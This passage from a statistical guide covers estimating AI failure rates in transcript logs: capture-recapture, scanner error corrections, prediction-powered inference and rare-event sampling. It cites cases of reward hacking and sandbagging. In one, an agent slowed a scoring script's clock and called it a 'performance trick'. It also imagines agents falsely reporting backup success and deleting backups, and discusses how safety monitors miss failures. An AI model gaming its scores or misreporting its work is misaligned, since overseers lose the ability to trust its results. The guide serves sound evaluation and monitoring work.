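METR found five cases, so the formula suggests there was a sixth that both methods missed. The monitor's recall would then be 4/6 (67%) and the score search's 3/6 (50%). METR didn't make this calculation itself.

With so few cases, a single miss can change the estimate a lot. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared cases, METR would still have found five in total, but the formula would give 3 × 3/1, or 9. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

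A bigger problem is that detectors often miss the same failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Each of two detectors finds 80% of the obvious failures and 10% of the subtle ones, independently within each group. Each finds 52 failures, and about 39 of these are the same. Together they find about 65, and the formula estimates a total of 52 × 52/38.8, or about 70. The evaluator would think that about 5 failures were missing, when about 35 are.

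The formula gives a wrong estimate here because the failures both detectors find are mostly obvious ones. The first detector finds about 75% of the failures the second found, so its recall appears to be about 75% when it is 52%. Failures that neither detector can find don't affect n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate leaves them out.

A blind spot in only one detector causes less error. METR's score search finds only successful cheating, so it missed many failed attempts that METR found by reading whole groups of o3's runs. If the monitor spots successful and failed attempts equally well, its recall on the cases the score search found is still a fair estimate of its recall on all cases. If it is worse at spotting failed attempts, that recall estimate is too high, and the estimated total number of cases is too low.

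It therefore helps to pair detectors that use different evidence. A keyword list and an LLM scanner both rely on the transcript's text, so both may miss a failure that leaves no clear trace there. Pairing either of them with scores, run times or database records reduces this risk. However, if one detector mainly finds failures that the other tends to miss, the overlap will be unusually small and the estimate too high.

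The evaluator also has to confirm the cases by hand before using the formula. METR says both of its methods have a very high false-positive rate. False positives that appear on only one list raise n₁ or n₂ but not m, which makes the estimated total too high.

Different searches often miss the same failures, so the capture-recapture figure is best treated as a rough lower estimate of the total. If it disagrees with a good random sample of the remaining logs, the random sample deserves more weight.

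### Failures with nothing to search for

Many failures produce no complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong; 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed. A keyword list containing only user complaints could therefore have found at most about a fifth of the failures.

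This definition of failure is broad and includes answering a slightly different question from the one the user meant. The 79% also partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user never replied to the first answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user replied to the new answers, so the test can't show whether today's users complain more or less often.

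"Invisible" here means that the user didn't object. A careful reader or an LLM may still see the problem in the transcript, so the random sample of the remainder can catch such failures. It is also the best check on a keyword list that relies too much on complaints and apologies. Other failures need outside evidence. If an agent falsely reports that a backup succeeded, the transcript may look normal, and only a check of the backup system will reveal the error.

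Some failures are visible only when someone compares several transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for a script that encrypts files and saves the key. In a separate conversation, the user asks for a web page that tells someone their files are encrypted and demands a bitcoin. Each request might have an innocent explanation, but together they are the main parts of a ransomware attack.

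Reading random transcripts will almost never find these combinations. If both conversations are in the invented log's remainder, the chance that a sample of 800 includes both is about 1 in 15,000. Even if it did include both, a reader who labels one transcript at a time might not connect them. The estimated recall of 71% therefore applies only to failures that a reader can recognise in a single transcript.

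Stein and colleagues built Meerkat to search for such combinations. It groups similar transcripts, and an LLM agent inspects the groups and looks more closely at suspicious ones. They tested it on attacks whose parts were scattered among many harmless transcripts. In the biology cases with 100 harmless transcripts for each harmful one, a monitor that read one transcript at a time had an average precision near 0. This measure is 1 when every harmful transcript ranks above every harmless one, and random ranking would give about 0.01. Meerkat scored 0.142 with one of the models tested, which is much better than chance but still low.

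A search like this can also miss everything on one run and succeed on the next, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are no failures. On a difficult hacking case, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the transcripts better than chance in one of the ten runs at the lowest level and in five of the ten at the highest, which used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

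Meerkat also found cheating that earlier audits had missed. On CyBench, a set of hacking tasks, it identified 16 cases among 464 successful runs (3.4%), which the researchers confirmed by hand. That is about four times the rate in previous estimates. But looking up a published solution is often visible in a single transcript, so much of this gain may come from a more thorough search rather than from comparing transcripts.

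To estimate how common combined failures are, the evaluator has to change the unit of counting. One option is to draw a random sample of users, read everything each of them did in a set period, and report the share with at least one such failure. This takes more work per unit and misses attackers who spread their requests over several accounts, but it gives the reviewer a chance to see the pieces of a failure together.

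## Allowing for errors in the labels

The estimate of 845 failures in the invented log assumes that people labelled all 1,000 sampled transcripts correctly. A scanner could label all 100,000 transcripts, so the evaluator wouldn't have to extrapolate from a sample, but scanners make mistakes. When a failure is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more flags than there are failures.

### Why most flags are false

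When METR tested LLM scanners on MALT, it set each one's threshold to flag 5% of the benign runs, because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that setting, the best scanners caught 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs.

Suppose the invented log actually contains 845 failures, and a scanner with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate runs over it.

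| | Failures | Harmless transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 718 | 4,958 | 5,676 |
| Not flagged | 127 | 94,197 | 94,324 |
| Whole log | 845 | 99,155 | 100,000 |

The scanner flags 5.7% of the log, nearly seven times the true prevalence. Only about one flag in eight is a real failure, because the scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and these outnumber failures 117 to 1. Reading every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take about 950 hours. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

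The scanner might do worse on a real log than it did on MALT, because a real log contains benign runs and several kinds of bad behaviour together. METR's main test compared runs that showed the behaviour in question with entirely benign runs, and left out runs with other kinds of bad behaviour. When METR put those back in, the scanners produced more false positives, often by flagging sandbagging as reward hacking or the reverse.

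Recall may be lower too. METR's scanners missed a few obvious cases that its staff found in other ways. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster but instead made the scoring script's clock run a thousand times slower. A comment in the code called this a "performance trick". A scanner based on OpenAI's o4-mini scored the run 0 out of 10 for cheating, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

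### Subtracting the false alarms

If the evaluator knows how often the scanner is wrong, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence. Let p be the prevalence, q the flagged share, r the recall and e the false positive rate. Flags come from failures that the scanner catches and harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake:

q = p · r + (1 − p) · e

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − e) / (r − e)

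This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from LLM judges. In the invented log, it gives (5.676% − 5%) / (85% − 5%), or 0.845%, which is correct because the example started from the true error rates.

A real evaluator has to estimate those rates, and a small mistake in the false positive rate changes the answer enormously.

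| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.07% |
| 4.5% | 1.46% |
| 5% | 0.845% |
| 5.5% | 0.22% |
| 6% | −0.41% |

The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, 5.676% and about 5%, so an error of half a percentage point in either is nearly as large as the difference between them. Recall affects the estimate much less. Assuming recall of 80% or 90% instead of 85% would only change the estimate to 0.90% or 0.80%.

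Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected estimate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates:

Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · e(1 − e)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − e)²

Here n is the number of transcripts scanned, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless transcripts and failures that people labelled to measure the scanner's errors. The first term is small because the scanner can process the whole log, which makes n large. The third is small because p² is tiny. So nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which is the uncertainty in the false positive rate.

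People would have to label about 22,000 harmless transcripts to match the standard error of 0.18 percentage points that the evaluator got from reading 1,000 transcripts in two strata. MALT has 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs. In a set that size, an observed false-positive rate of 5% has a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.5%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from below zero to 2.3%.

Lee and colleagues also offer a rule for dividing the labelling between failures and harmless transcripts, but it assumes a nearly perfect scanner, for which the flagged share is close to the true rate. For this scanner, the rule gives about 10 harmless transcripts per failure, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 72.

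If people have to label transcripts anyway, the evaluator could just count the failures among them. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than counting, given the same number of human labels and unlimited scanning. At a prevalence of 0.845%, a scanner with equal error rates on failures and harmless transcripts would have to be right more than 99.2% of the time on both. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks had rates much closer to 50%, where the correction is most likely to be more precise than counting.

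### Using one correction for two models

When comparing models, measuring the scanner's error rates once and reusing them in the correction saves work, but it can make the better model look worse if the error rates differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's recall minus its false positive rate (Youden's J) was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In this test, a correction that shared error rates between the models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

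Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. He adds that sharing is justified only if the interval for that difference includes zero, and that even then it may not be.

For rare failures, these checks can miss the problem. The scanner in the invented example has a J of 0.80, higher than any in Fiedler's case study, but a small error in the assumed false positive rate can still change its corrected estimate a lot. Suppose two models both fail in 0.845% of transcripts, but the scanner wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless transcripts and 5.5% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer explanations. Correcting both results with a false positive rate of 5% gives estimates of 0.845% and 1.46%. The second model appears to fail 1.7 times as often, although J differs by only 0.005. The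 evaluator would do better to compare the false positive rates directly, but would need a very large number of harmless transcripts from each model to do this well.

### What carries over from a validation set

Evaluators usually test a scanner on a set with a much higher share of failures than the log, and precision from such a set is useless for the log. The same scanner, with the same 85% recall and 5% false positive rate, has very different precision on three sets:

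- In a set that is half failures, 94% of its flags are real.
- In the evaluator's enriched sample, with 62 failures in 1,000 transcripts, 53% are.
- In the log, 13% are.

An evaluator who multiplied the log's 5,676 flags by 53% would estimate about 3,000 failures among the flagged transcripts, but there are only 718. The F1 score depends partly on precision, so it also changes with the share of failures in the set, falling from 0.89 on the half-and-half set to 0.22 on the log.

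Recall and the false positive rate are more likely to carry over, since neither depends on how common failures are in the set. Lee and colleagues make it the central assumption of their method that both carry over, but they warn that this can fail if the scanner's results also depend on another feature that differs between the two sets, such as length or style.

Keyword enrichment creates this kind of difference. The harmless matches contain the same suspicious words as the failures, so a scanner will probably flag them more often than other harmless transcripts. Suppose it flags 20% of the harmless matches and 4.8% of the other harmless transcripts, which is still 5% overall. In the enriched sample, where matches are overrepresented, it would flag about 7% of the harmless transcripts. Using 7% as the false positive rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative prevalence. Weighting the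 labelled transcripts brings the rate back to 5%.

Recall has the opposite problem, because failures that a keyword search finds tend to be explicit, as when an agent writes "I should have asked", and these are also easier for an LLM scanner to catch. If the scanner caught 92% of the failures among the matches and 68% of those in the remainder, its overall recall would be 85%. But 60 of the evaluator's 62 confirmed failures are matches, so the unweighted figure would be about 91%. Weights would correct this on average, but the result would be extremely noisy with only two failures from the remainder. Overstating recall has little effect on the corrected prevalence, but it matters more if the evaluator reports that the scanner misses fewer than one failure in ten.

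Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from everything else and 99.0% accuracy across all four categories. It isn't clear which model produced those scores, because they name GPT-5 as the scanner they validated but credit the result to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next sentence. The size of the validation set is also unclear. They give it as both 400 samples and 25% of their dataset, but 25% of the 1,247 transcripts they describe would be about 312.

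Dubois and colleagues had one researcher do all the labelling, which they justify by saying that refusals are relatively objective. After reviewing the results, they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same validation set again. A score from that second run would overstate the scanner's performance, because they had already used the set to revise the definition.

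Even if the 0.998 is right, it would be weak evidence that the scanner works for a rare failure. Suppose that 200 of the 400 samples were harmless and the scanner flagged none of them. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the scanner would raise about 1,500 false alarms in the invented log, more than the 845 failures. It may still be excellent for refusals, which were common enough in those logs to lower the models' scores.

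### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a scanner labels everything, people label a random part, and the evaluator uses the difference between the two sets of labels to correct the total. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The basic estimate is:

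p̂ = flagged share of the log − (flagged share of the human-labelled sample − failure share of that sample)

Suppose people read 1,000 random transcripts from the invented log and find 8 failures, and the scanner flags 57 of the same transcripts. In this sample, the scanner overstates the rate by 4.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5.68% gives 0.78%.

The estimate is unbiased and doesn't require calculating recall or a false positive rate. But it is very noisy here, because the number of flags in a sample of 1,000 easily varies by about seven. With 64 flags and the same 8 failures, the estimate would have been 0.08%. The evaluator would have done better to ignore the scanner and report 8 failures in 1,000.

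A refined version, PPI++, lets the evaluator decide how much to trust the scanner:

p̂ = failure share of the sample + λ · (flagged share of the log − flagged share of the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the scanner. In this example, the variance is lowest when λ is about 0.12. This is close to the difference between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged transcripts, so each surplus flag effectively counts as an eighth of a failure. With 64 flags in the sample, PPI++ gives 0.71% instead of 0.08%.

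The table applies the variance formulas to the invented log, with 1,000 human labels each time.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 1,000 random labels | 0.87 |
| Basic PPI | 0.70 |
| Counting failures in the random sample | 0.29 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |
| Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately | 0.17 |

PPI++ reduces the variance by only about 10% compared with counting, which is like getting 110 extra human labels. The scanner's 5% false positive rate limits the benefit. If that rate were 0.1%, with the same recall, PPI++ would reduce the variance by about 74%.

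Chen and colleagues prove that basic PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any estimate from the same data can be. Their proof assumes that transcripts are chosen for human labelling without regard to the scanner's output. An evaluator who runs the scanner first can use its output to choose them and get a much more precise estimate. In the last row of the table, people read 353 of the flagged transcripts and 647 of the others, and the evaluator weights the results as for any stratified sample. The scanner's errors then affect only the precision of the estimate, just as a bad keyword list would. But the 647 unflagged transcripts would contain only about one failure on average, so the interval needs the same care as the one for the keyword remainder.

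PPI also works with samples that aren't simple random ones. Let s be the scanner's label for a transcript, y the human label and π the inclusion probability:

p̂ = (1/N) · [Σ sᵢ over the whole log + Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ over the human-labelled sample]

If π is constant within each stratum, this is a stratified form of PPI, and the evaluator can multiply s by a λ chosen separately for each stratum. With the error rates assumed above, this would cut the variance from the matches by about 45% but the variance from the remainder by only 2%. Since the remainder contributes nearly 90% of the variance, the total would fall by about 7%.

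In an active form, π is higher for transcripts on which the scanner seems likely to be wrong, so people read more of them. This requires a good measure of the scanner's uncertainty. METR found that its scanners rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so the raw score would be a poor measure of it. As with any sampling by score, the evaluator also has to keep every π well above zero.

Lee and colleagues object that PPI becomes biased when the human-labelled transcripts have a different failure rate from the log, whereas Rogan-Gladen can remain unbiased. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test data and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. This is a good reason not to use PPI with last year's validation set, but it doesn't apply if the evaluator draws the transcripts for human labelling from the current log with known probabilities.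 Because Rogan-Gladen is so fragile when failures are rare, drawing a new sample is usually the better choice.

### When people mislabel or disagree

All these methods treat human labels as correct. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the people who label transcripts not be shown the scanner's verdict or told what the researchers expect to find, and that researchers who validate their own scanners shuffle the order of the samples. These precautions matter a lot when false alarms are common. In the random sample of 1,000, the scanner's 57 flags might include 50 false ones. If labelers who saw the scanner's explanations accepted five of the false ones as failures, the count would rise from 8 failures to 13 and the estimated prevalence from 0.8% to 1.3%.

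One careful reader may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For a more subjective one, such as whether an answer was harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers. The researcher can combine their labels by majority vote or in a statistical model.

For rare failures, the percentage of transcripts on which readers agree is almost meaningless. Suppose two readers label the same 1,000 transcripts, each marks 10 as failures, and they never pick the same one. They still agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%. Measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

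(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each marked 1% of the transcripts at random would agree on 98.02% of them, so the score here is about −0.01, which means no agreement beyond chance. It is also worth reporting how many transcripts both readers marked as failures and how many only one did.

Some disagreements come from careless mistakes, which a second look resolves, but others come from the definition of the failure. MALT's labels count an attempt at the behaviour even if it fails, and METR acknowledges that it can be ambiguous whether an agent attempted something. In the invented log, readers might disagree about an agent that tried to delete a table but lacked permission. The evaluator can settle such questions with a written rule and apply it to every transcript, including those that readers have already labelled. Where reasonable people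 would still disagree, Lee and colleagues suggest that the target of the estimate may be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single true label. For instance, a transcript that two of three readers call a failure could count as two thirds of a failure.

A simpler option is to have readers mark borderline cases and then calculate the prevalence with and without them. If 12 of the 60 failures among the matches and one of the two in the remainder were borderline, the estimate would be 0.845% with them and 0.60% without them. That gap comes from how failure is defined rather than from sampling error, so reading more transcripts wouldn't close it.

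Second readings are most valuable in the remainder, where each label has the most weight. Rechecking just the failures can only lower the estimate, so the second reader should also get a random batch of transcripts that the first reader called harmless, without knowing how the first reader labeled any of them.

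## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the logs

Sampling, weighting and scanning all depend on the log containing some failures. A serious failure may be so rare that the log has none, yet still happen later, when people use the model far more. Suppose the company in the invented example worries that an agent will delete a customer's backups. Only two commands can delete backups, so a search for either would find every case. The search finds none in the 100,000 transcripts. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the agent goes on to handle 100 million conversations, at that rate it would delete backups in about 3,000 of them.

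Even much rarer failures can happen many times in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

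A log also contains only one of the many answers that the model could have given to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When 10,000 answers to each question were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. An evaluator who can run the model again can therefore measure failures that don't appear in the log.

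### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weights them to correct for the alteration. This is the same principle as weighting a logged transcript to correct for its chance of selection, but the outputs are newly generated instead of taken from the logs.

1. Choose the prompts and define the failure, so that a person or an LLM judge can label each output.
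2. Alter the model so that it fails more often. The evaluator can add an instruction to the prompt, fine-tune the model, or do what Angell and colleagues did and shift its internal activations in a direction that separates harmful examples from harmless ones.
3. Draw k outputs from the altered model and label them.
4. For each failure x, calculate the probability of that exact text under the real model, p(x), and under the altered one, q(x). Each is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens.
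5. Add up p(x)/q(x) over the failures and divide by k.

estimate = (1/k) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failures

The altered model produces output x with probability q(x), and each occurrence has weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the output's probability under the real model. Each output therefore contributes p(x) on average, so the estimate is unbiased, provided the altered model can produce every failure that the real model can.

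Suppose the real agent deletes backups with the first command in 2 runs per million and with the second in 3 runs per million. The true rate is 5 per million, so direct sampling would take 200,000 runs on average to produce one failure. The altered agent uses the first command in 20% of runs and the second in 0.1%. If, for simplicity, we treat all runs with the same command as one output, a failure with the first command has a weight of 0.000002/0.2, or 0.00001, and a failure with the second has a weight of 0.000003/0.001, or 0.003.

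In 1,000 runs of the altered agent, the evaluator can expect about 200 failures with the first command and one with the second. The first group's weights add up to about 0.002, and the single failure with the second command has a weight of 0.003. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 5 per million. But the single failure with the second command counts as much as 300 of the others, so the estimate depends heavily on how often that command happens to appear.

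| Failures with the second command | Chance | Estimate per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 5 |
| 2 | 18% | 8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 11 or more |

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a failure's weight. It gives the number of equally weighted failures that would be about as informative as the batch. If the batch of 201 failures includes one of the second type, the effective sample size is only about 3. Without that failure, it rises to 200. The check therefore gives its best result when the batch has missed the more common type of failure.

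Angell and colleagues found that 1,000 weighted answers generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 direct ones, and they report efficiency gains of 10 to 20 times overall. However, they left out questions for which the 10,000 direct answers included no harmful one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rarest failures. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about making someone feel inferior 5 times in a trillion, a rate too low to check by direct sampling. They also had an LLM reword the question 25 times without trying to trick the model, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 1.5 in 1,000. An evaluator who knows the rate for one prompt may therefore know almost nothing about the rate for users who ask for the same thing in other words.

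Agent transcripts are harder still, because each transcript's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every token. If the real model's probability were 1% higher than the altered model's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be about 21,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the altered model with the real one, or by switching to the real one after the first few tokens, so that the probabilities of the later tokens cancel. They tested only single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage.

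### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

When training makes a failure rarer, measuring whether the training worked becomes harder. As their main example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Samples of 2,000 outputs from the original model and 2,000 from the fine-tuned one typically contain no failures, so they can't show which model fails less often.

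ALE starts by amplifying the failure. At each token, it compares the log-probabilities under the original model, p_M, and the fine-tuned model, p_N, and exaggerates the difference:

log p_α = log p_M + α · (log p_M − log p_N) + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values change the original model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, so failures become more common.

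The next step is to find a good value of α for measuring. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise in a roughly straight line, then bends when failures become very common. ALE searches for the top of the straight part without labels. It draws a small batch, usually 128 outputs, at each of many values of α, and calculates how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's. This distance is a rough substitute for the failure rate. In the main example, this search gave α = 4.5.

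To make the estimate, ALE draws 1,024 new outputs at the chosen α and labels them. In the main example, 124 of them failed, or 12%. The line's slope, s, comes from how quickly the probability of each failing output changes with α, averaged over the failures. ALE then follows the line down to the model of interest, at α = β:

estimated rate at β = measured rate at α · e^(−s(α − β))

With an invented slope of 1.7, a rate of 12% at α = 4.5 would give about 1 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. Small errors in the slope matter a lot over such a distance, so a slope 10% steeper would lower the result to 0.4 in 100,000. As a cross-check, ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same 1,024 outputs.

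Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's extrapolations with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short code expressions and 12 for whole functions. Each direct count included at least five failures, and the largest took about 200,000 outputs. The extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases and was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Direct sampling with the same number of labels would often have found no failures. In a wider set of 49 rates for short expressions, counting failures in 1,024 direct outputs gave zero for 30.

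The budget of 1,024 covers only labelled outputs. For the short expressions, ALE used about 14,000 labelled outputs but generated 50,000 in total. A version of importance sampling that used labels to choose its altered model needed 56,000, all labelled. ALE therefore saves much more labelling than computation. This would help an evaluator who pays people to read outputs, although programs did the labelling in these tests.

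#### When the amplified failures are the wrong ones

Importance sampling did well on the short expressions, where each failure took a single form. It sometimes failed badly on whole functions, which can go wrong in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues explain the errors by coverage, the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows five of the 12 function results, with each estimate divided by the direct rate, so 1 means perfect agreement.

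| Task and stage of training | Direct count | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling, same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File loading, step 8 | 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier | 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, earlier | 37 in 5,120 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

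In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct rate, because resampling a batch can't add kinds of failure that the batch lacks. In the second row, the estimate was 11 times too high, because the batch included one rare failure with a very large weight. An evaluator without the direct counts would not know the coverage, so they could not tell which estimates to distrust.

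The extrapolation was closer when coverage was low, but some of this may be luck. With zero coverage, ALE had measured its slope entirely on programs that didn't appear among the directly counted failures. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), an earlier version of the idea, gives an example of how this can make an estimate too low. Suppose the real model calls users "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" ten times in a million. The altered model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Extrapolating from the altered model's insults would predict about 1 insult per million answers, when the true rate is 11.

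Reichherzer and colleagues also set ALE to give no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. This rule excluded one pair of models, for which the extrapolation would have been 11 and 71 times too high. They added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that pair, so it still needs a test on new cases. All the evidence comes from one base model writing short code, and the researchers picked the function tasks by hand.

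Even the direct counts depend on what counts as a failure in the test. Every file-loading failure counted at steps 8 and 9 came from a program that used the safe loading function but didn't handle an error correctly. These programs failed the security test, but that isn't evidence that they would load a malicious file. Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate could therefore mislead someone who wanted to know how often the model writes exploitable code.

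### Sampling towards an extreme score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, found rare outputs without using a second model. They studied how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read, using a readability index based on the lengths of words and sentences.

The method takes a completion, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that favours harder text. Repeating this many times, with a gradually stronger preference, produces samples from a tilted distribution:

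p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−λφ(x))

Here φ is the readability score, and a negative λ makes high scores more likely. The researchers combined samples from several values of λ and weighted them to recover the probabilities under the real model.

Dorman and colleagues compared the tilted samples with 4.2 million completions drawn directly, using about 400 million generated tokens for each method. The direct sample had few or no examples of the most extreme scores, while the tilted samples gave estimates of probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could measure. These estimates are less certain than those from direct sampling because each completion depends on the one before it. The researchers discarded the start of each chain and any samples that failed a convergence check. Even so, when they doubled the length of the chains, a few of the most extreme estimates changed by nearly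 100%. They conclude that such estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

The samples also showed that the rare, high-scoring completions were often very repetitive. In one, the model repeated "ru" more than 50 times, which the index treats as a very long word. Someone who saw only the estimated probability might have assumed that these completions were sophisticated prose.

The basic method requires only the model's completions, not its token probabilities. It works best with a score that changes gradually, because the evaluator can't tell from a yes-or-no label which harmless outputs are closer to being failures. To study deleted backups, the evaluator could have a judge rate how destructive each command is, but would then have to check that commands with higher ratings are closer to deleting backups.

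### Extrapolating from the highest-risk prompts

The methods above mainly estimate how often a model fails on chosen prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead ask how bad the worst prompt will be when users send many more of them. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the failure, which can be above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. They then convert it into a score:

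ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, they assume a straight-line relationship, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend the line. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows:

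| Number of prompts | Failure probability that one of them should exceed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on LLM-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. For most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings for these requests, the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

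Defining failure as producing one particular sentence is narrow. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword specific to the substance. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of 1.5, but the test needed at least a million answers. Importance sampling could reduce that number.

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that the line stays straight, and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Extrapolating from the invented log to 100 million conversations would reach that limit, and extrapolating to billions would exceed it.

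Schwarzer and Niekum found a setting where the method consistently fails. They took real prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

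One possible reason is that real use contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If only one user in a million asks an agent to free up disk space during an emergency, a log of 100,000 transcripts probably contains no such request. The ten riskiest prompts in the log may not help predict how the agent would respond to one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models so that their worst scores follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main, artificial tests.

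### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

An evaluator has to define a failure before using any of these methods. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime work on German ciphers by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet on the list. The evaluator sorts the failures from a random sample into kinds and calculates:

share of new kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures

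Suppose random reading had turned up 62 failures, and 6 of them were each the only one of their kind. We would then estimate that about 10% (6/62) of further failures will be of new kinds. This is because if we set aside each of the 62 failures in turn, 6 of them have no match among the other 61.

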